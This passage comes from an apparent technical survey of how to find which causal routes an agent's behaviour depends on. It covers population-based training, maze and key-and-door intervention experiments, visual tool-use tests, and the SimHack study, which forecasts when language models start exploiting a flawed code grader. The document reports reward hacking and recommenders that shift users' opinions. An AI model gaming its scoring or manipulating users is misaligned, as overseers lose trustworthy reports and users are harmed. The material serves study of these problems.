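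An outer loop can open this route by adding up rewards over several steps or by picking up a correlation between cooperation and reward. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that ran REINFORCE on total reward, cooperation appeared if the total covered several steps, but not if it covered only one. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. The researchers suggest that it picks up the correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

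The same correlation can mislead a short-sighted learner that has no outer loop. If past moves were equally likely to be cooperative or not, Q-learning would estimate the value of defecting at 0 and of cooperating at −0.5, and it would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0, and defection following defection, which earns −0.5. The algorithm treats the reward it sees when it cooperates as the effect of cooperating. Under starting conditions the researchers arranged to get this result, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those conditions, it always defected.

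Krueger and colleagues found similar effects in supervised learning, where a system learns to predict the answers supplied with its training examples. In their test, the system predicted two quantities that each averaged zero, so the best immediate prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Systems did not learn to use this effect under ordinary training, but they did under population-based training.

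They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often, so some drift in interests and the user base was inevitable. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At accuracies above 60%, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy, so better prediction alone does not explain the difference. Below 60% it caused less, perhaps because weaker learners could not exploit the new route.

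Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions go to another learner, nearly eliminated the effect in the simple tests but did not help in the news simulation. Short-sighted training, as in *MONA*, therefore removes a route only if nothing outside the learner selects for long-run results. For example, a company that trained several short-sighted recommenders and kept whichever performed best over a year would add an outer loop that selects for such results.

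A learned reward can also open a route. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, as though those opinions had not changed. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this removes the route through opinions depends on where the model comes from. If designers fit it to past users' clicks, a change in how posts influence opinions would change the data, which would change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. The policy would therefore adapt to how people can be influenced, even though the diagram shows no incentive to influence them.

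### Training has to find the route

Even an algorithm that takes account of a route cannot learn to use it until the agent has tried it during training. Langlois and Everitt's convergence results for Q-learning and Sarsa require every action to be executed in every state infinitely often. Agents usually explore by choosing a random action some of the time, but this may not meet the requirement, because an override rule could stop certain actions from ever being executed. UH-CMA-ES can score a policy without this requirement, but in the environment with the simulated task it took orders of magnitude more data than the other algorithms to find the best policy.

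For language models, each attempt at a task is called a rollout. If a rollout takes some rewarded route with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ rollouts takes it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each rollout independently has a probability of $p = 0.001$ of taking the route, the chance that at least one does is 1.6% for 16 rollouts and 6.2% for 64. Once a rollout takes the route, the reward makes the route more likely in later rollouts, so a small difference in early exploration can greatly change when the behaviour becomes dominant.

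Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict that moment before training begins. They trained language models on programming problems whose automatic scoring had a known flaw, and defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts exploited the flaw. The model's initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict onset. Some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later, and the same model's onset varied widely with the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems. More rollouts per problem could bring the onset forward, which is consistent with the calculation above.

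SimHack does not simulate the network. It keeps a table $S_t$ with the probability that a rollout on each problem will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated rollouts $B_t$ from these probabilities and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies on each problem, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. In practice, SimHack applies a similar update to the log-odds.

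Deng and colleagues fitted these terms to 10 training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then made predictions for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans, using only rollouts that the larger model had produced before any reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also estimated each plan's typical onset from five real training runs of the larger model. They tested both estimates against five further runs, and averaged over many ways of dividing the ten:

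| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across plans | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The second figure measures how well each method ranked the eight plans, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Five real runs did worse than a simulation, which shows how much onset varies by chance between runs of the same plan. One of the eight plans had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because hacking never became dominant before training ended. Without that plan, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting early onset, meaning the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached the halfway point.

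Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose between orderings of the same problems. In real training, the four orderings they selected delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orderings. Starting with the easiest problems tended to bring hacking on sooner, possibly because the hard problems then come late in training, when the model has already discovered a hack and correct solutions are too rare to compete with it.

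These predictions need much more information than a diagram contains. SimHack can estimate when a hacking route will take over only if someone has already identified that route and labelled it in the reference runs. The new training plan must also draw on the same pool of problems as those runs. Other forecasts need data from the training run itself. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a score, measured by probing a model during training, that crossed a warning threshold an average of about 40 steps before sustained reward hacking began.

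## Testing a finished policy by intervening on its surroundings

After training, an experimenter can find out which route a policy relies on by changing its surroundings and recording what it does. The policy no longer learns, so any difference in its behaviour comes from the rule it already has. Déletang and colleagues developed tests of this kind for black-box agents, which don't require the experimenter to see inside the network.

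### Designing the test

A test has five steps:

1. Name the rival routes that could each explain the policy's behaviour in training.
2. Find a manipulation for which those routes lead to different actions.
3. Decide at random, in each episode, whether to apply it.
4. Run many episodes and record what the policy does.
5. Compare its behaviour with and without the manipulation.

In the grass-and-sand maze, the possible causal routes ran through the pill and the floor, and moving the pill to the other arm separated them. Randomising which episodes have the pill moved ensures that nothing else differs systematically between those episodes and the rest. If an experimenter moved the pill only in mazes with a sandy floor, for example, the sand could explain a change in the agent's choices.

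The first two steps depend on ingenuity. Déletang and colleagues could easily see that the floor might matter in a small maze, but they don't expect inspection to work in general and found it unclear how to automate the search.

Intervening can answer questions that observation alone cannot. In another of the paper's examples, a red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random. The other tries to match it, but makes a random move 10% of the time. Observation doesn't reveal which agent leads, because both arrangements produce the same pattern of matching steps. The experimenters therefore forced the red agent to the left. If the blue agent then went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.823. If it went left, the probability fell only to 0.361, since a leader would still go left half the time.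 Repeating the trial can strengthen the evidence. By the same figures, if blue went left in five such trials in a row, the probability would fall to about 0.05.

### Memory or position

The experiment with the corridor and the tile follows all five steps. A grass tile at the entrance means the reward is in the left arm, and a sand tile means it is in the right arm. The rival routes from the tile to the choice of arm run through the agent's internal memory and its position in the corridor.

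Ordinary runs cannot show which of these routes an agent relies on, because both agents walked up the side nearest the reward in at least 98% of runs. Pushing the agent to the opposite wall makes its position conflict with its memory. Déletang and colleagues decided at random whether to push, and used 1,000 runs for each case.

| | With internal memory | Without internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left after grass, not pushed | 0.996 | 0.990 |
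| Goes right after sand, not pushed | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Goes left after grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Goes right after sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The push shows that the second agent relies on its position. We can also compare agents on the same side that saw different tiles. On the right-hand side, the agent with memory goes left with probability 0.996 if it saw grass and about 0.004 if it saw sand. For the agent without memory, the probabilities are 0.107 and about 0.023. A gap of 8 percentage points remains, although this agent cannot remember the tile. Perhaps the push did not leave it in quite the same place as an agent that had walked there by itself. If so, the manipulation blocked the route through position almost completely.

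### When the manipulation changes nothing

If a policy behaves the same with and without the manipulation, that is evidence that it does not rely on the route, but several other explanations are possible.

Changes in individual decisions can cancel out on average. Suppose moving a pill makes an agent switch from left to right in half of all episodes and from right to left in the other half. The agent still goes left as often as before, although the pill affected every decision. In statistics, *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes the hypothesis of no average effect, which goes back to Neyman, from Fisher's stricter hypothesis of no effect on anyone. The stricter hypothesis is relevant here because a response incentive concerns individual circumstances.

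*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that data from studies of people never identify effects on individuals, because each person either receives the treatment or does not. Déletang and colleagues avoid this problem with a simulator that can rewind an episode, change one thing and run it again with the same random seed, which fixes all the chance events. The experimenter can then see whether the manipulation changed the decision in that episode.

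A second cue may also have hidden the first one's influence. One of the optimal policies in agent A's training mazes was to go left if either the pill or the floor pointed left. Moving the pill can change which way this policy goes only when the floor points right. Pearl gives a medical example in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If we give the drug but keep the patient's aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the drug appears to have no effect, but the effect appears if we fix the aspirin at a higher level.

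So a null result shows that, in the conditions tested, any reliance the policy has on the route is too small for the test to detect. Testing the pill with both kinds of floor extends the conclusion to more conditions, and running more episodes makes it possible to detect weaker reliance.

### How many episodes to run

The number of episodes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that a policy takes some action with probability $p_1$ in ordinary episodes and $p_2$ under the manipulation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

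$$n \approx 7.8\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes. A fall from 0.98 to 0.50 needs only about ten per group. A change from 0.50 to 0.55 needs about 1,600, and one from 0.50 to 0.51 about 39,000. Even a small number of runs would have revealed that the agent without memory loses its way, but ruling out a slight dependence on a cue takes far more.

Suppose the experimenter replays each episode with and without the manipulation. If the decision changes in none of $n$ episodes, we can be 95% confident that the manipulation changes it in fewer than about $3/n$ of all such episodes. With 1,000 episodes, that limit is 0.3%, so the experimenter would probably miss a route that matters in only one situation in ten thousand, unless they sought that situation out.

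Déletang and colleagues report the number of runs but no confidence intervals, and they warn that omitting them could lead an analyst to underestimate the probability of failure. Running more episodes with one trained network also does not show what policy another run of the same training would produce.

### Manipulations that the policy never met in training

A policy may behave oddly under a manipulation only because the situation is new to it. In another experiment, an agent was trained to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a square room. It collected the reward there with probability 0.986. When the experimenters moved the reward, the probability fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. An agent trained with rewards throughout the room collected the reward with probability at least 0.985 in every quarter.

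This shows that the first agent's skill does not extend to the whole room, but it does not show which causal route the agent relies on. The agent might head south out of habit and sometimes come across the reward on the way. Or it might respond to the reward's position but steer badly where it has had little practice. The success rate does not distinguish these explanations, though the agent's paths might.

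A manipulation is easier to interpret if it is built from familiar parts. An agent pushed across the corridor ends up on a side where it often walks in other episodes, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain its failure there. Adding a control also helps. The control is a change that looks just as unusual but should make no difference under any of the rival explanations. If it disrupts the policy as much as the real manipulation does, the test has not shown which route the policy relies on.

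Sometimes researchers can't rerun the agent. Déletang and colleagues considered an agent seen only once, taking a red pill from one of two rooms while the other was locked. To estimate what it would have done had the other room been open, they trained two reference agents, one to collect red pills and the other green. Assuming that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type, they calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red pill again. This estimate depends on that assumption, and if the unknown agent was trained in some other way, the reference agents might be useless for predicting its choice.

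### Which route an effect takes

An experiment may show that a cause affects an outcome without showing which routes the effect takes. A path-specific effect is the part of the effect that travels along one chosen route while the other routes are held fixed.

To measure a direct effect, we can hold the intermediate variables constant. The push did this, because it fixed the agent's position and left memory as the only route from the tile to the choice of arm. Measuring an indirect effect is harder. As Pearl points out, no variable lies on a direct arrow, so there is nothing to hold constant that would block it. The alternative is the kind of nested counterfactual that appeared in the recommender example. Let $x^*$ be the baseline value of the cause, $x$ the new value, $Z$ the intermediate variable and $Y$ the outcome. The natural indirect effect is

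$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{x^*}\big]$$

In the medical example, we would withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Only the aspirin could then account for a change in recovery. This is difficult because we would have to see the same patient with and without the drug.

The definition holds the cause at its baseline, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that we can equally well hold it at the new value. The two versions can produce different values if the intermediate variable matters more in one condition than in the other.

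### The key-and-door experiment

Déletang and colleagues tried to measure a path-specific effect in a room with a key and a door. A reward lies behind the door, which starts open in some episodes and closed in others, and an agent needs the key to open it. Agent A had trained with both open and closed doors. Agent B had trained only with closed doors and always fetches the key. (These are not the agents from the grass-and-sand maze.) The experimenters wanted to know whether the state of the door affects the reward by way of the agent's decision to collect the key:

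$$\text{door } D \;\to\; \text{key } K \;\to\; \text{reward } R$$

They estimated these probabilities:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the reward, in runs where it took the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Gets the reward, in runs where it did not | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Gets the reward if made to take the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Gets the reward if kept from taking it | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Takes the key when the door is set closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
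| Takes the key when the door is set open | 0.513 | 0.996 |

When the experimenters controlled whether agent A had the key, going without it cut A's success by about half. The key seems to make almost no difference in the first two rows because A leaves it behind only when the door is open and the key is useless.

The last two rows show that A responds to the door and B does not. However, A also picked up the key in about half of the runs with an open door, although the description of the experiment suggests that it does so only if the door is closed.

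To estimate the effect along the whole route, Déletang and colleagues chained the two links together:

$$f(D=d) = \sum_{k} P\big(R=1 \mid do(K=k)\big)\,P\big(K=k \mid do(D=d)\big)$$

For agent A and an open door, this gives

$$f(\text{open}) = 0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 = 0.502 + 0.242 = 0.744$$

The same sum for a closed door is 0.978, so the effect along the route is 0.978 − 0.744, or about 0.234. For agent B, the effect is about 0.001. Déletang and colleagues conclude that A uses the route from the door through the key to the reward, whereas B uses only the link from the key to the reward.

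### What the chained figure measures

The conclusion about the two agents is sound. However, the formula uses the key's average effect across open and closed doors, and the key matters only when the door is closed, so 0.234 is not the path-specific effect for either state of the door.

We can separate the two cases if we assume that half the doors are open and that an agent without a key gets nothing when the door is closed. The 0.497 in the table must then come entirely from open doors, where the agent succeeds without a key with probability 0.994. When the door was closed, agent A nearly always took the key and got the reward in 96.0% of runs, which implies a success rate of about 0.962 with the key. The rest follows by subtraction. Closing the door raises the probability that A takes the key by 0.998 − 0.513 = 0.485, so we multiply the effect of the key by this amount:

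| | Reward with key | Reward without key | Effect of the key | Effect along the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Door held closed** | 0.962 | 0 | 0.962 | 0.467 |
| **Door held open** | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| **Average** | 0.979 | 0.497 | 0.482 | 0.234 |

The route is worth nearly half of the reward when the door is held closed and almost nothing when it is held open. The published figure is the average of the two, so it would change if the experimenters used a different mix of open and closed doors, even if the policy stayed the same.

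The average measures a different effect, which *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the "population intervention indirect effect". This effect is measured by leaving the cause at its natural value and changing only the intermediate variable. Without background variables, the paper's formula is the same as the chained one. For agent A, it describes what would happen if the agent treated the key as though every door were open, while half the doors stayed closed. The agent's success rate would fall from 0.977 to 0.744. This helps in judging how much the agent's performance depends on checking the door, but it is less useful for judging whether the agent checks, which the probabilities of taking the key already show.

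Multiplying average effects along a route can also give a wrong answer even when the door is held fixed. Suppose the key's effect is measured with every door closed, and there are two kinds of room. Half the rooms have a side entrance, so the key is unnecessary, and the agent fetches it only if it sees a closed door. The other half have no side entrance, and the agent always fetches the key. The door's state changes whether the agent fetches the key in the first half of the rooms, and having the key changes the reward in the second half. Multiplying the two fractions gives an effect of 0.25, but the door does not affect the reward through the key in any room.

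*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) credits Miles with discovering this flaw in measures that draw the intermediate variable at random instead of using the value it would have had for the same individual. Fulcher and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, in effect, that no such hidden differences between cases exist. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) reports that this assumption cannot be tested, because it concerns what the same case would do under two conditions that never occur together.

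The cause may also change something else that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that in most settings such a variable makes the average natural effects impossible to identify. In a maze or a room, the agent's position could easily be such a variable. A closed door may alter where the agent walks, which may affect both whether it comes near the key and whether it reaches the reward in time.

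With a simulator, the experimenter can compute the nested counterfactual directly:

1. Run an episode with the door open and record whether the agent takes the key.
2. Run the same episode, with the same random seed, with the door closed.
3. Run it once more with the door closed, but give or withhold the key to match the record from the first run.
4. Subtract the reward in the third run from the reward in the second, and average over many episodes.

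The result is the effect along the route with the door held closed. In the imaginary building with side entrances, it would correctly be zero. Swapping the roles of the open and closed door gives the effect with the door held open. The two effects should be reported separately, since one may be large even when the other is zero.

### Seeing an image and merely asking for it

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to language models that can examine pictures. These models can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image before they answer a question about it. The enlarged image may inform the answer, but the tool call itself may also shift the answer, for instance by making the model more confident in an earlier guess.

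Letting the models use the tool raised accuracy by anything from nothing to several percentage points on a set of 191 questions about fine details. This comparison cannot separate the two routes, because switching off the tool removes both the call and the image. Wang and colleagues therefore let the models call the tool but returned a crop from a random part of the picture every time. These are the accuracies for three of the six models they tested:

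| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 83.3% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Tool | 83.3% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Tool, random crops | 83.8% | 23.6% | 30.4% |
| Random crops, forced to answer at the limit | not reported | 36.6% | 73.0% |

DeepEyes was as accurate with random crops as with the right ones. The other two models' accuracy fell sharply, but the loss of visual information explains only part of the drop. These models often flagged the crop as wrong and requested another. Mini-o3's calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and many runs reached the limit of 12 calls without an answer, which counted as a mistake. When the researchers made the models answer at that point, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered most of its accuracy.

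The result also depended on what replaced the requested crop. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.8% with random coloured noise but 61.8% with a plain black image. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture. An obvious fault can lower the score less than a plausible but irrelevant image, so a test with only one kind of replacement could give a poor estimate of how much the model depends on the tool. Scores also varied by chance, with three runs of the random-crop test using different seeds giving Qwen3-VL-8B 30.4%, 36.1% and 28.8%.

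To isolate the image, Wang and colleagues froze the model's transcript just after a call and changed only the crop that came back. They then measured the model's preference for the correct option, $g$, as its probability for that option minus its probability for the most likely wrong one. The contribution of the image is

$$\text{visual evidence gain} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}}$$

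The call is the same in both cases, so its own influence cancels out. On average, $g$ changed as follows over a call:

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in $g$ with the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise in $g$ with a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Visual evidence gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |

For DeepEyes, 87% of the rise would have happened with an irrelevant crop, compared with almost none for Qwen3-VL-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise with a random crop entirely to the call. This may overstate the call's role, since a random crop comes from the same picture and could contain something useful.

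A gain of zero can also have more than one cause. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the model no longer needed the image because it already preferred the correct option by more than 0.95, so the image could add almost nothing. In its other calls, the average gain was 0.55, so the model does use the image when it can help.

Wang and colleagues sorted the runs into groups and found that the tool's benefit was concentrated in a minority of them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the 20.9% of runs they call "calibrated" added 7.6 percentage points to accuracy, more than the tool's net benefit of 6.9 points across all runs. They classed another 70.7% as "calling without looking", meaning the image had no causal effect on the answer.

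That label is too broad. A run gets it if the model was already confident before its first call, or if no image in the run produced a gain of at least 0.01. The second condition includes runs where the image misled the model, since a misleading image has a negative gain. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, even the best image had an average gain of −0.43.

### Perturbing actions at random

These tests all begin with a list of possible routes. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, try to do without one. They add a small random amount to each action as the finished policy runs, then record the states, actions and total reward. From these data, a program learns a summary with only two variables: a cause $Z$, calculated from the states and actions, and the total reward $Y$. In the summary,

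$$Y = \alpha Z + W$$

where $\alpha$ is a number and $W$ is noise. The program also learns how much each pattern of perturbations shifts $Z$. It adjusts both calculations until the summary responds to perturbations in nearly the same way as the real episodes do. Because $Z$ is a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time step, an analyst can plot the contributions and see what raises or lowers the reward.

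Kekić and colleagues used the method on policies that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. One policy did better when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the bias came from the policy. For a second policy, the summary indicated that pushing harder in one direction would raise the reward. Recordings confirmed that this policy often let the pendulum tip over and then swung it through a full circle to recover. In simulated robot table tennis, the method showed that the arm received less reward when it swung forward too early and that it did worse on balls that bounced close to the net.

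The perturbations have to be large enough to affect the reward but small enough to leave the policy's usual behaviour intact. Kekić and colleagues chose the strength at which performance just began to drop. They also needed 100 episodes for each of 100,000 perturbation patterns. For table tennis, collecting this data took about 3,400 hours of processor time.

They proved that the summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, but only for a certain class of causal models and only if it matches the real system exactly under every possible perturbation. They conjecture that if the perturbations leave part of the range untested, infinitely many summaries could satisfy their basic measure of fit. Adding a term to the training objective that favours a bell-shaped distribution for $Z$ helped in experiments with weak perturbations.

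Changing an agent's actions reveals the causal routes from those actions to reward, whereas the maze experiments test which observations led the policy to choose them. In the grass-and-sand maze, steering agent A towards the wrong arm would show that the choice of arm matters, but an experimenter would still have to move the pill or change the floor to find out what A was following.

### Graphs learned from recordings

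In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn a causal graph of an agent's behaviour without manipulating anything. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources and build armies. Experts first choose variables that people can understand, such as the number of soldiers of each type. A statistical model then uses recorded games to estimate how each variable affects the change in every other, adjusting for the remaining ones. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the middle 95% of the estimated effects all have the same sign.

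These arrows represent causes only if the chosen variables include everything that influences both of the variables an arrow connects. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and add that the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

The graphs do fairly well as surrogates. In a small version of MicroRTS, they predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, the decision tree was better, with 94.1% against 91.4%. The comparison with the decision tree covered only situations in which the graph assigned the action a cause. Eight experienced players also predicted what would happen next in a game. All eight answers given with the help of a graph were right, compared with four of eight without one.

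A graph can accurately predict an agent's recorded behaviour and still show the wrong causal route. In agent A's two training mazes, the pill and the floor always agree, so a graph with an arrow from the pill to the choice of arm would predict A's behaviour as well as one with an arrow from the floor.

Some arrows also depend on how strict the statistical test is. When Zhang and colleagues widened the interval from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from their graph of MicroRTS, and three more did at 99%. Two of those three linked the agent's heavy soldiers with its ranged ones. In a graph of one game, Zhang and colleagues had interpreted a pair of arrows between the same two variables as a trade-off in the agent's strategy. An experimenter could check that interpretation by adding heavy soldiers at random moments and counting how many ranged ones the agent then builds.

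## Testing a prediction by changing the task and training again

Intervening on a trained policy can show which route it relies on, but not why training produced that policy. Suppose the mouse that chooses left or right on an icy row of squares cannot see the cheese and always goes right. It may go right because the cheese has usually been on the right, or just because it has a habit of turning right. If we move the cheese for a single trial, the mouse goes right in either case. To find out which explanation is correct, we have to move the cheese for many trials and let the mouse learn again.

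We can test a prediction about which causal routes an agent relies on by changing the environment or the objective and training again. If training reliably produces a different policy, the consequences we changed were part of the reason for the old one. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

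### Mechanised causal graphs

A causal influence diagram shows how variables affect one another within a single trial. A mechanised causal graph also has a node for the rule behind each variable, which Kenton and colleagues call its mechanism and mark with a tilde. For the mouse, $D$ is the choice, $X$ the square where it ends up and $U$ whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. $\tilde{X}$ is the probability $p$ that the mouse moves the way it chose, and $\tilde{U}$ is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right. Apart from the arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, the graph contains

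$$D \to X \to U, \qquad \tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}, \qquad \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$$

An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second if all the other mechanisms stayed fixed. Here, the mouse's rule depends on how slippery the ice is and on where the cheese tends to be.

Placing the mouse on a particular square in one trial sets $X$, which is an intervention after training. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes $\tilde{X}$, which is an intervention before training. To measure the mouse's decision rule, we watch many trials after its learning has settled.

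A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and one that goes left gets it the rest of the time. The difference between them is

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

so going right is better when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it:

| | Goes right | Goes left |
|---|---|---|
| **Original task** ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.9$) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
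| **Cheese moved** ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.1$) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Ice more slippery** ($p = 0.25$, $q = 0.9$) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Both changes** ($p = 0.25$, $q = 0.1$) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse frozen after the original task always gets the success rate in the first column, while one that learns again after each change gets 0.70 every time.

The formula also shows how a retraining test can miss a real dependence. If $q$ fell only to 0.6, going right would still succeed 55% of the time, so a mouse that cared only about cheese would not change its policy. It also wouldn't change its policy if we moved the cheese and made the ice more slippery at the same time. A retraining test must therefore alter which policy is best, and it should change one mechanism at a time.

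Arrows between mechanisms can also show a dependence that the ordinary diagram omits. In the actor-critic algorithm, where the single-decision test gave the wrong answer, arrows lead from the state's mechanism to the critic's and from the critic's to the actor's.

### Finding out what a system is trying to achieve

So far, we have assumed that we know which variable is the decision and which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for discovering this by experiment:

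1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, vary one and check whether the other changes. If it does under any settings, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism $\tilde{W}$ to another $\tilde{V}$, make everything that $W$ directly affects ignore it. Check whether $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$.
3. Undo that change, and make everything that $V$ directly affects ignore $V$. Check whether $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$.
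4. If the response survived step 2 but disappeared in step 3, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility.
5. Treat decisions and utilities that these arrows link together as belonging to one agent.

Step 2 separates what the system values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it stands. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese itself affects nothing further in the graph, so this step has nothing to disconnect, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese tends to be.

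Step 3 checks that the system adapts because of the effects of its choice. If the mouse slid to the same square whatever it chose, moving the cheese would no longer change its rule. If a variable still responded, it would be for some other reason, and the procedure would not classify it as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent finds an optimal policy after every change. Another is that an agent always chooses the same policy when several are equally good. This was not guaranteed in agent A's two mazes, where four policies tied and training runs with different random seeds could settle on different ones. An experimenter who changed something between two runs might therefore mistake a difference in policy for a response to the change. The remedy is to train several times under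 each condition and compare the results as groups.

The other assumptions are that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, that the experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, and that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group. The last assumption excludes some realistic cases. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure labels them as a single agent. The procedure also misses an agent whose choice affects another agent's reward but not its own.

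The full procedure needs many training runs, so it is most practical in simulations, where experiments are easy to run. But we can also test a single arrow, for instance by limiting how far posts shift opinions in a simulator and retraining the recommender.

### Frozen policies and models that adapt in conversation

Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

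The words "in general" matter for language models, which can change their behaviour during a conversation even though their weights are fixed. Suppose a model plays the mouse's game fifty times in one conversation and sees the result of each round. If the cheese is usually on the left, a capable model may start by going right and switch after a few rounds.

Whether this model is an agent depends on what we count as one trial. If each round is a trial, the model's rule for later rounds depends on what happened in earlier ones. Kenton and colleagues take this approach to model a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options and learns from their payoffs. Their procedure identifies the algorithm's choice as a decision, and by the same reasoning the frozen model is an agent. If the whole conversation is one trial, the model has a single fixed rule that maps every possible history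 to a move. Changing the game does not change that rule, so the model is not an agent.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the graph includes. In their example, an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that its readings will be correct. The blueprint is the decision if the graph includes it. Otherwise the thermometer is the decision, because somebody would have built a different one for a different temperature scale.

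They also count people as agents partly because we can easily tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. We can tell a language model the same thing. If we treat the message only as a way to carry out the intervention, a model that changes its moves has adapted its policy, but if we draw the message as an observation, the model has only responded to an input, as agent B did when the pill moved. The claim about frozen policies therefore holds for an agent like the mouse in its single-choice task but is too simple for a model that can learn from its context.

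For such a model, a change that lasts for several turns is not purely an intervention after training. The first response after the change shows what the model already relied on, if the model has had no sign of the change. Later responses show whether it can adapt. Finding out why training gave it that ability would take another training run.

### Removing a route from the objective

We can change what the agent is rewarded for instead of changing how the world works. If we think the agent behaves a certain way because of one route to reward, we can remove that route from the objective, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears.

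Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for doing this. They divide the environment's state into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$, which is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political beliefs are an example. The agent earns reward only for effects that do not pass through $Z$. Let $a$ be the action under consideration and $\bar{a}$ some default action. Apart from a constant, the objective is

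$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}(\varepsilon)$$

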